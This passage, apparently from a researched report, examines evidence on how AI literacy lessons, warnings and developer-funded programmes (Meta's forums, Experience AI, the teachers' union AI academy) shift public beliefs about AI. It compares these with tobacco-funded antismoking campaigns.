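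Average scores rose from 53% to 67% after the interactive tutorial on datasets, and from 69% to 81% after the one on diversity. But they also rose among people who had no lesson, from 46% to 58% and from 63% to 71%. After adjusting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three groups on the topic taught. The interactive group did better than the untaught group on questions about topics it had not studied, which is some evidence of a broader benefit. The trial didn't measure whether people came to trust AI less or think it more dangerous, so it can't show whether learning to spot a biased hiring tool changes a person's view of AI in general.

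### Warnings about AI

A warning that tells people what to worry about can work within a minute. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models make unintended mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

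Without the warning, people's opinions moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Pooling the results in points instead of percentages gave a reduction of about 2 points. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

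So people became more guarded against persuasion by chatbots but hardly changed their opinion of AI as a whole. It is less clear whether they became better informed. The topics were contested ones, such as housing policy, on which a chatbot may well have good arguments, and someone who ignores all of them learns nothing from them. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look for ways to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical.

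Zhou and colleagues gave longer warnings, which did lower people's trust. They showed 384 participants a series of cards describing risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The other 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". Everyone then read the same five conversations, in which ChatGPT answered questions about topics such as diabetes and loneliness. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had not.

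Cards organised around health risks lowered trust more than cards about the risks of language models in general. Some people also learned why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities and often can't trace its sources. This explanation may have lowered trust a little more than naming the risks alone, but the effect was too small to be sure of.

The cards lowered trust most among people who had scored lowest on the knowledge test, bringing it closer to that of the top scorers. Zhou and colleagues say this corrected misplaced trust. That is plausible, but they assume the better-informed group had the right level of trust. They could have asked doctors to grade the five ChatGPT answers and then checked whether the cards helped people tell the good ones from the bad. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and those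 who turned to one for company still preferred it to a web search.

A few participants formed new false beliefs. One read an example about privacy as showing that AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Another took a chatbot's mention of a user's age as proof that it was secretly collecting data. These participants became more wary partly because they misread the cards.

### The Harvard book talk

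The largest-sounding change in beliefs about risk comes from a Harvard book talk on the evening of 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys of people who attended. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from the moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

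Before and after, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and it moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

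| How much people said they already knew about the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

There was no control group, so nobody knows how a similar audience would have answered after an hour on another subject. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are also unusual. They started at 50%, whereas the median answer of AI researchers to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. About half of the 180 or so people present are missing from the results, including 40 who answered only the first survey and may have been less impressed. Some of the rest may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves,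 which is a reason to want someone else to repeat it.

The rise also does not show that anyone became more accurate. The question had no deadline, so events could prove a low estimate wrong but never a high one. No one tested whether the audience had learned any facts or could restate the counterarguments. Confidence did increase, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale across the whole audience and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little.

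Before the talk, audience members who said they knew the arguments for AI catastrophe well did not give reliably higher or lower estimates of its likelihood than newcomers did. This may be more informative than the rise in estimates after the talk.

### Which way knowledge pushes

General knowledge of AI does not consistently make people see it as more or less risky. People who did well on tests of AI knowledge were less afraid of AI in one large study and trusted it less in another, and both reactions could be sensible. Someone who knows how a chatbot produces its answers has good reason to double-check its medical advice, and may also find it harder to imagine it turning against humanity. Her doubt about that danger could still be wrong, because knowing how today's chatbots work doesn't settle what a more powerful system would do.

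The message seems to matter more than knowledge of how AI works, at least for the first hour or so. Health warnings lowered trust in health advice, a warning about persuasion made people harder to persuade, and a talk about extinction raised estimates of its likelihood. In each case, people moved toward the message they had just heard. That would also explain why lessons on how AI works had such modest effects on trust, since they don't clearly indicate whether to worry.

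This conclusion depends on comparing studies that used different people, questions and topics. A direct test would randomly assign people to a reassuring lesson, an alarming lesson or a lesson on an unrelated subject, all factually correct, and then ask everyone to judge the same true and false claims about AI risk. None of these trials did that. The auctions of genetically modified food came closest, because people bid differently for the same potatoes depending on whether they had read the industry's text or Greenpeace's. The AI trials also measured effects within a single session, so the changes could have faded by the following week.

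Knowledge may matter most because it limits how much a message can change someone's beliefs. Zhou and colleagues' cards affected trust most among people who knew least, and at Harvard the newcomers' estimates rose most. This pattern is tentative, because the first result comes from an exploratory analysis and the second relies on people's own accounts of what they knew. If it holds, whoever first teaches people about AI influences their beliefs more than anyone who teaches them later, and many children will get that first lesson at school.

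## What developer-funded AI programmes have been shown to change

Developers pay for many people's first lessons about AI, and some also pay for forums where the public discusses how it should work. Few developers have published evidence of what participants believed before and after. The most detailed figures come from Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models. People who attended its forums became more positive about AI and learned some facts about it, but they also came to want tighter rules for some AI products.

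### Meta's 2023 forum

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the event as a deliberative poll, with surveys before and after. A control group of 1,108 people also answered two surveys but was not briefed and did not take part in the discussions. Stanford's report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), gives the results.

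Meta chose the countries, all of which had many Meta users. Its AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies, a news site that observed the event. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company whose work on the forum Meta sponsored, developed the educational materials. An advisory committee then vetted the briefings and supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. Meta says it developed the materials for its forums jointly with Stanford and other outside experts, so it probably had some say in this forum's materials too.

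Participants received a 50-page information pack and attended two sessions of about three hours each. They talked in groups of 8 to 12, moderated by software, and then questioned a panel of six experts. They discussed 38 proposals on matters such as whether chatbots should seem human, tell offensive jokes, take part in romantic relationships or reuse past conversations. The proposals on reusing conversations concerned a company's own conduct, but none of the main questions was about when a company should release a model or how governments should regulate it.

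Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments set a "ceiling" on such discussions before anyone has chosen the participants. A company that helps set the agenda can do the same. Deliberative polls can cover regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 about the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people.

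### What participants came to believe

The table shows how the share of people who agreed with each statement changed in 2023, in percentage points.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | +4.1 | +4.6 | +8.8 | +4.6 |
| Chatbots save many companies time and resources | +0.3 | +5.4 | +9.8 | +4.4 |
| Chatbots help people become more creative | +4.9 | +9.1 | +6.8 | +4.7 |
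| People will feel less lonely with chatbots | +0.1 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +5.7 |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | +2.9 | +3.9 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
| Chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security | +1.9 | +9.7 | +7.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbots may misread questions or give wrong answers | −1.7 | +4.3 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| Chatbots will cost students their ability to think critically | −7.1 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −0.7 |
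| Chatbots increase the spread of fake news | −8.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |

Meta listed the increase in positive views first among the key findings (Broxmeyer, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). The figure combines only three questions, about AI's impact on the participant's own everyday life, work and personal life, according to a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) report on a later forum. A participant could therefore say that AI has been good for her and still expect it to harm the country.

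Participants' answers about whether AI has helped them are hard to mark right or wrong, because people are the best judges of that themselves. Their lives can't have changed much over a weekend, but some had tried a chatbot for the first time. The share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys. Someone who tried ChatGPT because of the forum and found it useful would have had good reason to change their answer.

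The growing awareness of bias was a gain in accuracy, although it does not flatter developers. Language models learn from text written by people and can repeat the prejudices in it. Developers train chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced answers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Chang and colleagues mark the 2.9-point rise in Brazil as statistically significant but not the 11.7-point rise in the United States. This is odd and may mean that they tested average ratings instead of the percentages.

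Participants learned less about chatbots' mistakes. Chatbots do give wrong answers, but after two days of discussion only 50.3% of Brazilian participants agreed that chatbots might do so, slightly fewer than before. Among American participants, the figure barely changed, at about 74%.

The drop in worry about students is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues do not mark it as statistically significant in any country, and in the United States it was under one point. The claim is also a sweeping forecast, so a teacher who expected chatbots to weaken some pupils' reasoning could reasonably disagree with it. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) later reported that many people who used ChatGPT to test themselves asked for practice questions, but OpenAI acknowledges that its broader homework data do not establish how often students practise and how often they get the chatbot to think for them.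 To find out whether chatbots weaken reasoning, researchers would have to test students' reasoning without a chatbot, preferably over several years.

None of the nine statements is clearly false, so the answers cannot separate accuracy from a general readiness to believe claims about chatbots.

The forum's five-question quiz is better evidence of learning. Averaged over the questions, correct answers rose from 30% to 34% in Brazil, 36% to 48% in Germany, 35% to 45% in Spain and 41% to 50% in the United States. The biggest gains came on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate". On questions with a single right answer, the gains coincided with a fall in "don't know" responses, which suggests that participants were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than abandoning false beliefs. The briefings contained all the answers, so the quiz could not show what the briefings had left out.

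Opinion did not shift most in the countries where people learned most. Germans gained about 11 points on the quiz and Brazilians about 4, but views of AI's impact improved by nearly the same amount in both countries. Brazilians also became less likely to accept three of the five warnings. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the Brazilian results show that people can become more favourable towards AI while learning very little.

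### What the control group can show

Some opinions also changed among people who did not take part in the forum. In Germany, for example, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 points on a ten-point scale among participants and by 0.50 points in the control group. The forum may therefore have caused only the remaining 0.19 points of the fall, which could easily be chance.

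Chang and colleagues publish the comparison with the control group for 36 of the policy proposals, but not for AI's impact, the beliefs about chatbots or the quiz. The results that matter most for accuracy and favourability are therefore only before-and-after changes. If the control group answered the same questions, the missing comparisons would be easy to add. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta has said it is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate its forum data, and they might be able to make these comparisons.

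For the proposals, 30 of the 144 comparisons (36 in each of four countries) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum probably did change some opinions. One of the clearest effects went against what a company might want. Compared with the control group, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history. A company could accept that rule, but it is stricter than having no rule.

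Differences in turnout could have distorted even these comparisons. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people and found 5,476 who were interested in the forum. It invited 3,974 of them to take part and put the other 1,502 in the control group. Of those invited, 38.9% finished, compared with 73.8% of the control group. The forum's two sessions took about six hours, while a survey takes a few minutes, so the people who finished the forum were probably more interested in the subject than those who finished in the control group.

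Suppose 40% of each group are curious about AI and would have become 10 points more positive between the surveys anyway, while the rest would not have changed. If curious people made up two-thirds of those who finished the forum but only 43% of the controls who finished, average opinion would rise by 6.7 points among participants and 4.3 among controls. The forum would seem to have made people more than two points more positive, even though it changed no one's opinion.

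YouGov weighted the results by age, gender, education and other factors, but none of these measures curiosity. Comparing the two groups' starting opinions helps a little, since they were similar in three countries, but in Germany they differed on 13 of the 36 proposals. A more cautious method would count everyone YouGov invited, including those who did not attend. If the Americans who stayed away did not change their minds, the 4.6-point rise in positive views would shrink to 1.9 points. This method would understate the effect on attendees, but avoid comparing keen participants with a broader control group.

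A rise in agreement can also come from people who previously had no opinion. The share of German participants who wanted entertainment chatbots to give edgier answers rose from 42.3% to 47.7%. The share who disagreed also rose slightly, because "don't know" answers fell from 19.2% to 5.3%. Stanford does not publish the "don't know" figures for AI's impact, so some of the apparent growth in enthusiasm may have come from people forming an opinion.

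### The later forums

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, with 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Positive views of AI's impact rose by 8 to 12 points in four of the countries but by only 1.1 in South Africa. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants also became more likely to think that AI agents save companies time and make people more creative, and less likely to think that proactive agents, which act without waiting for a request, are intrusive. These changes would suit a developer's interests, but participants also became less confident that AI can cure loneliness, whereas in 2023 they had become more confident.

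A forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices followed in November 2025. Among its 319 American participants, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% before the forum to 47.2% after it. This was still below the 49.8% recorded among Americans before the 2023 forum, though the two forums had different participants.

Positive views rose in all ten national samples, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But participants in every sample attended the same kind of event, and Stanford's table of results has no matching figures for the control groups. Participants generally enjoyed the forums, and spending a few pleasant hours talking about AI may be enough to make people answer more favourably.

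Participants in the 2025 forum became both more positive about AI and more demanding, so favourable views of AI and of a company's plans need to be measured separately. They came to see more value in AI glasses, which Meta sells, for developing skills. But opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

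Participants' knowledge improved unevenly. The share who correctly answered what "frontier AI" means rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, but only 13.4% could say what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before. Stanford concluded that deliberation had clarified definitions but "did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works". This forum also had a control group, but the published comparison covers only members' characteristics and their opinions before the event.

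Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an event in the same month on which Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash collaborated, with no single firm as sponsor. Academics and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefings for balance. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were happy to use AI agents for low-risk tasks and wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if users had to approve an agent's final action.

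James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, said the event was "building trust" as well as better technology. It is reasonable to hope for trust if companies adopt the safeguards that people ask for, but greater trust would not show that participants had learned anything.

### Experience AI

Experience AI is a set of free school lessons that the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, created with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google DeepMind and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, have funded the programme's expansion. Google DeepMind scientists and engineers worked on the materials, which feature the laboratory's research and present its staff as role models.

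The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report*, which uses data up to February 2026, records more than 30,000 trained teachers in 38 countries. The Foundation estimates that these teachers can reach 2.9 million young people, but this figure is not a count of pupils taught. Of the 23,985 students it surveyed, 87% agreed that they knew more about AI's benefits and risks.

The 87% figure measures self-reported learning. The Foundation reports no test of what students knew and no comparison with students who had not taken the lessons. Students may say they learned something to please a teacher, or because a lesson felt clear. Zhao and colleagues' tutorial on language models had already raised self-rated AI literacy without raising test scores. The figure is good evidence that students thought the lessons were worthwhile, but little evidence that their beliefs became more accurate.

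The question also asks about benefits and risks together, so a student who had learned about new uses of AI but no new dangers could truthfully agree with it. One Polish student did write that they now knew the risks of using AI and had not known them before. A Malaysian student had learned that AI automates routine tasks, improves decisions and creates new roles, which is an optimistic account of what it may do to jobs.

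Teachers' judgements have similar limits. In a follow-up survey of 1,104 teachers, 90% agreed that the programme had increased their students' knowledge of AI. But 16,955 teachers had answered the survey given after their training, so those who replied to the follow-up may have been the most enthusiastic. The Foundation also used lesson observations and interviews. These are useful for improving lessons but cannot replace a test.

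John Pierce, a primary school teacher in Kenya, is one of the Foundation's success stories. He once found AI puzzling, and now tells his pupils that "AI is not here to replace humans" but to work with them. This is far too confident as a forecast about work, since many of the AI experts in Pew's survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It may still comfort young children who have heard frightening stories.

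His wording also conflicts with one of the programme's better ideas. The Foundation tells its writers to avoid language that gives AI human intentions, so that pupils understand that people create and govern it. Saying that AI is "here" to do something suggests it has intentions, when in fact employers decide whether to use it to help their workers or replace them. A pupil who understood that could ask who makes the decision and who benefits.

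One teacher's summary does not show what the lessons contain, and Pierce may have chosen the words himself. The Foundation still printed them as an example of good results, without adding that experts disagree. OpenAI makes teachers a similar promise in its proposals for teenagers, that "AI will never replace them". Asking pupils in a test whether AI will replace some human jobs could show whether such reassurance has affected their beliefs.

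The funder's name seems to reassure teachers too. Kim Williams, who runs computing at a school in England, said she knew her department was "giving the right messages to the students" because the materials came from Google DeepMind and the Foundation. She also uses the lessons to correct pupils' misconceptions. Google DeepMind's expertise is a good reason to trust its explanation of machine learning, but a weaker one to trust its choice of which risks to discuss.

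### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

No published study appears to have tested people's beliefs about AI risk before and after lessons from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. In 2026, OpenAI held a series of training days for teachers with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity. According to OpenAI's *AI Skills Jam for K-12 Educators*, the sessions covered practical uses of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, such as planning lessons and writing to parents. OpenAI's *Helping K–12 educators build practical AI skills* (2026) gives the aim as helping teachers "move from curiosity to practical use". By that standard, a training day succeeds if teachers use ChatGPT afterwards, regardless of what they believe about its risks.

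Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned public consultations, which Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*. A company can use a consultation to learn what people want, but it cannot tell whether taking part made them better informed unless the consultation includes a knowledge test and a control group.

The randomised trial of Google's internet safety course is still the best-designed evaluation of teaching from a company that develops AI, although the course was not about AI.

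### A trial that would answer the question

A better trial would separate the effect of what a sponsor teaches from the effect of seeing the sponsor named. Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. Two groups would take a developer's lesson on AI, and two would take an equally long and well-made lesson by independent writers. In each pair, one group would see the developer named as the sponsor, and the other would see no sponsor named. A fifth group would take a lesson on an unrelated subject.

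Naming the developer as the sponsor of the independent lesson would be misleading unless the developer had paid for it. The simplest solution is for the developer to fund both lessons but have no say over the independent one. The groups that saw no sponsor would learn at the end that the developer had paid.

Before writing the test, researchers would need to agree with developers' staff and critics on a list of true and false claims. The claims would cover AI's benefits, user-side risks and developer-side risks, including some that neither lesson mentions. Participants would take the test before the lesson, straight afterwards and again three months later. The researchers would score accuracy and favourability separately. They could also ask participants how willing they were to use AI and whether they supported regulating it.

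To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each would need

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people, or 393 with less rounding. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 would put the average person in one group above 58% of the other. The five groups would need 1,965 people altogether, not many more than attended Meta's 2023 forum.

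Testing whether the sponsor's name matters more for one lesson than for the other would take about 785 people per group, because it requires comparing two differences. A trial in schools would also need more pupils, since classmates share a teacher and tend to answer alike. With classes of 25, if differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, the researchers would need 3.4 times as many pupils, or about 54 classes per group.

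Dropout would need as much attention as sample size. At the 2023 forum's turnout, researchers would have to invite about 1,010 people to end up with 393, and those who finished might be unusually keen. Researchers would do better to hold the lessons in ordinary class time, or pay people to finish, and to follow up everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they completed the lesson.

If the developer's lesson taught user-side risks as well as the independent lesson did but left people worse at judging claims about developer-side risks, critics would have direct evidence that its selection of facts matters. If both lessons made people equally accurate, and the developer's also left them more favourable to AI, the critics' case against that lesson would be much weaker. If accuracy were the same whether or not people knew who had paid, naming the sponsor would not be enough to protect pupils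 from what a lesson leaves out.

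## Whether independence from the funder can be secured

A company can pay for a lesson without writing it by giving the money to a union, a charity or a university and letting that body decide what goes into the teaching material. This might answer the objection that sponsored lessons favour the sponsor through what they omit. The arrangement is too new in AI teaching to have much of a record, but tobacco companies have paid for antismoking campaigns both with and without control over them.

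### Two antismoking campaigns

The cigarette maker Philip Morris began its "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign in 1998. The Associated Press article *Tobacco company's anti-smoking ads less effective than watchdog group's, study says* (2002) describes adverts in which teenage athletes turn down cigarettes, including a girl who later earns a black belt in karate. The adverts gave no figures for deaths from smoking.

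Also in 1998, tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 American states $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits. Under the settlement, the states set up an independent body, later called the American Legacy Foundation, to reduce smoking. Its board included governors, state legislators, attorneys general, health experts and a student. In February 2000 it launched "truth", a campaign about the companies' marketing and the illnesses their products cause. In one advert, teenagers dragged body bags to a cigarette company's office to represent the 1,200 people a day who die from smoking. Tobacco money paid for both campaigns, but Philip Morris controlled the content of only one.

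*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the campaigns using two national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one just before "truth" began and one ten months into it. The surveys reached 3,439 and 6,233 teenagers, with a response rate of about 52%, according to a foundation report on the same data (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002). In the second survey, 75% remembered a particular "truth" advert and 66% remembered one from Philip Morris.

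The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth* reports that, between the surveys, the number of teenagers who agreed with various beliefs promoted by the "truth" campaign rose by between 6.6% and 26.4%. Teenagers who had seen "truth" adverts were more likely to hold these beliefs. Those who had seen Philip Morris's adverts generally were not, and they were less likely to believe that cigarette companies lie about the harm smoking does. They were also more open to smoking. The link between seeing "truth" adverts and weaker intentions to smoke was only marginally significant, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts*.

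The foundation had commissioned this study of its own campaign, and its president co-wrote it. Philip Morris's head of youth smoking prevention replied that the share of high-school students who smoked had fallen from 36.4% to 28.5% in five years, and that his company's adverts had contributed. The fall was real, but it doesn't show which campaign, if either, contributed to it.

### Comparing teenagers who remember different adverts

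Teenagers who remember an advert may differ from those who don't in ways the advert didn't cause. Teenagers already tempted by cigarettes may pay more attention to any advert about them, which could make Philip Morris's campaign look harmful. Those who already distrust cigarette companies may remember the adverts that attack them, which would make the "truth" campaign look more effective than it was.

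Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) reduced this problem in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* by surveying the same pupils three times between 2000 and 2002 and controlling for their initial beliefs. The table compares pupils who often saw each campaign with those who rarely or never did. High-risk pupils are those who had tried smoking or were open to it when the study began.

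| Outcome at the last survey | Odds among pupils who often saw "truth" | Odds among pupils who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes a third of people who start smoking by 18 will die of it (high-risk pupils) | 84% higher | No reliable difference |
| Same belief (low-risk pupils) | About double | 41% higher |
| Believes cigarette companies try to get young people to smoke (high-risk pupils) | 29% higher | No reliable difference |
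| Same belief (low-risk pupils) | More than double | No reliable difference |
| Has formed an intention to smoke soon | 52% lower | 76% higher |
| Has started smoking | 25% lower | No reliable difference |

Philip Morris's campaign was associated with a more accurate belief about the danger of smoking, at least among low-risk pupils, but it did not change beliefs about the companies' own conduct. An AI course that taught pupils to use chatbots carefully but never mentioned how developers behave could produce the same pattern.

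The study has serious weaknesses. Only 47% of the 34,740 pupils completed all three surveys, and fewer than 1,000 of those had often seen "Think. Don't Smoke". The researchers had planned a better test, randomly choosing some communities to receive extra "truth" advertising. But the extra adverts barely changed how many pupils said they had seen the campaign, and smoking did not differ reliably between the communities. So the results in the table still depend on pupils' memories of seeing the adverts.

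*Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* used television ratings from 75 media markets, rather than young people's memories, to estimate how many adverts they would have seen. It then compared the estimates with 103,172 pupils' survey answers about smoking. Tobacco companies' adverts aimed at young people had little relation to smoking in either direction, which makes it doubtful that "Think. Don't Smoke" pushed many teenagers into smoking and more likely that it did very little. The companies' adverts telling parents to talk to their children looked worse, as each extra viewing went with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month among older pupils.

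There is better evidence that "truth" worked. A later analysis, summarised in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database, put youth smoking at 18.0% in 2002 and estimated that it would have been 19.6% without the campaign. On that estimate, "truth" accounts for about 22% of the fall between 1999 and 2002.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of editorial control, because the campaigns also differed in style. "Truth" aimed at rebellious teenagers, while Philip Morris's ads mostly showed firm non-smokers. But control probably explains some of these differences, since Philip Morris would probably have refused to pay for the body bags if it could. The companies also had not chosen to fund "truth" in the ordinary sense, because they were settling lawsuits.

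The foundation was independent of its funder but not neutral. It set out to reduce smoking and chose which facts to present with that aim. This is easy to defend for cigarettes, which have few benefits to weigh against the deaths they cause. But an independent body that taught only AI's dangers would also leave people with a lopsided picture.

Independence did not make the money secure either. In a press release from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American health group, Corr (2002) was already asking the tobacco industry to make its payments to the education fund permanent. Davis and colleagues note that by 2009, funding for "truth" was less than half its 2001 peak.

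### The teachers' union academy

The American Federation of Teachers is trying to get editorial control by contract. In July 2025, developers promised its National Academy for AI Instruction $23 million: $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten in the country, so the companies' money comes to $57.50 per teacher.

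The union's terms are fairly strong on paper. Gecker reports that educators design and lead the training, the union owns the materials, and sessions must include tools from several companies. At a workshop in San Antonio, teachers tried Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT and Copilot, although Google had not paid for the academy.

OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) values $2 million of the company's contribution as in-kind support, consisting of engineering help, computing access and technical guidance. The company also promises teachers and course developers priority access to its technology, credits for building their own classroom tools and help with connecting AI tools to the academy's learning platform. A course writer with free credits from OpenAI has a reason to build her examples around its models, even if nobody asks her to.

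Critics doubted from the start that the union could stay independent. In The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?*, the education writer Audrey Watters says the academy is more "a storefront" than an academy. Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank on AI, questions whether the union's members want AI training. Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher in Indiana who trains other teachers, says companies' sessions tend to lead back to their products and spend little time on pupils who let AI do their thinking. Zarek Drozda, who campaigns for data science teaching, welcomes the money but worries that the lessons will cover only how to use AI.

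Rob Weil, the AFT's research director, replied that developers could take part only if they accepted training that favoured no particular tool. That answers the worry that the training would promote Microsoft's products, but not Drozda's concern. A workshop could give equal time to five chatbots without covering whether a school needs one or what their developers do about safety.

The labour movement's ties with Microsoft also go beyond this grant. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a post on a labour blog, describes an earlier partnership in which Microsoft promised the AFL-CIO, the federation the AFT belongs to, that it would stay neutral when affiliated unions tried to organise workers. A union might reasonably value that promise more than the money for training.

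### A proposed tax and a privacy agreement

On 27 May 2026 Randi Weingarten, the union's president, said that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that she said this while announcing a plan the companies probably disliked. She called for bans on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for under-16s, and for a tax on large technology companies. The tax would fund help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, not an equivalent of the "truth" campaign. Under the plan, however, the federal government would also develop AI safety research and teacher training independently of developers.

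Weingarten complained that the companies had been slower to accept the academy's privacy and safety standards, which would require them to change their products. Microsoft accepted them in September. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes the agreement as a 30-page memorandum between the company and the academy, with provisions for audits and legal enforcement. Microsoft may not train AI models on pupils' or teachers' data, except for some safety-related data. It must report breaches within 72 hours and may not offer pupils companion chatbots. It may still "improve products" with records of how people use its tools once it has removed identifying details, although researchers have shown that AI models can often identify the people such data describe.

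The terms took effect on 1 November, but they only protect pupils in districts that add them to their contracts. Those districts can end a contract or seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early December. Anthropic has since adopted the standards too. In September, Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had also said it was willing to make such an agreement.

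Some parents were unimpressed. Kelly Clancy, who campaigned against AI in New York's classrooms, told Keierleber that the standards were "a giant nothingburger" because they did not deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being. A critic in Common Dreams objected that the deal does not address whether pupils should use AI products in school at all. Still, a contract that stops a company from training AI on pupils' essays protects pupils more than a lesson telling them to be careful what they type.

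### Has the union been captured?

Capture occurs when a body that should serve the public, or its own members, comes to serve an industry. In its simplest form, a union takes an industry's money and stops criticizing it, and the AFT did not do that. Less than a year after the academy was announced, it demanded a tax on its funders' industry and restrictions on their products. It also got Microsoft to accept binding terms. Its New York affiliate, which helps run the academy, supports the city's one-year ban on most pupils' use of AI tools.

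Weingarten's statement about the curriculum is some evidence, since she had little reason to flatter the companies on the day she proposed taxing them. But she also negotiated the partnership and would be embarrassed if it had gone wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the academy's lessons with independent ones, and nobody has published a test of what its teachers believe before and after training.

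A company can keep a promise not to interfere and still influence the lessons. Trainers may leave out an awkward topic because they expect the funders to dislike it. They may also sincerely see AI much as the companies do, since they chose to work at an AI academy. At the San Antonio workshop, a trainer told teachers that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". She may well be right, and no company needed to tell her to say it.

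A union can criticise its funders in public and still leave important topics out of its lessons, because its president and the people who write the lessons have different jobs. It can fight its funders over privacy, where its members have an obvious interest, and leave the safety testing of new models out of its workshops. The partnership also gives companies a respected ally. KEYT reports that when Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in 2026, its press release quoted the union's president, Randi Weingarten, praising the company's privacy commitments. Her praise may have been deserved, but in August Anthropic clarified that teachers who uploaded pupils' work without their district's approval might still break federal privacy law.

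### Researchers who work with Google

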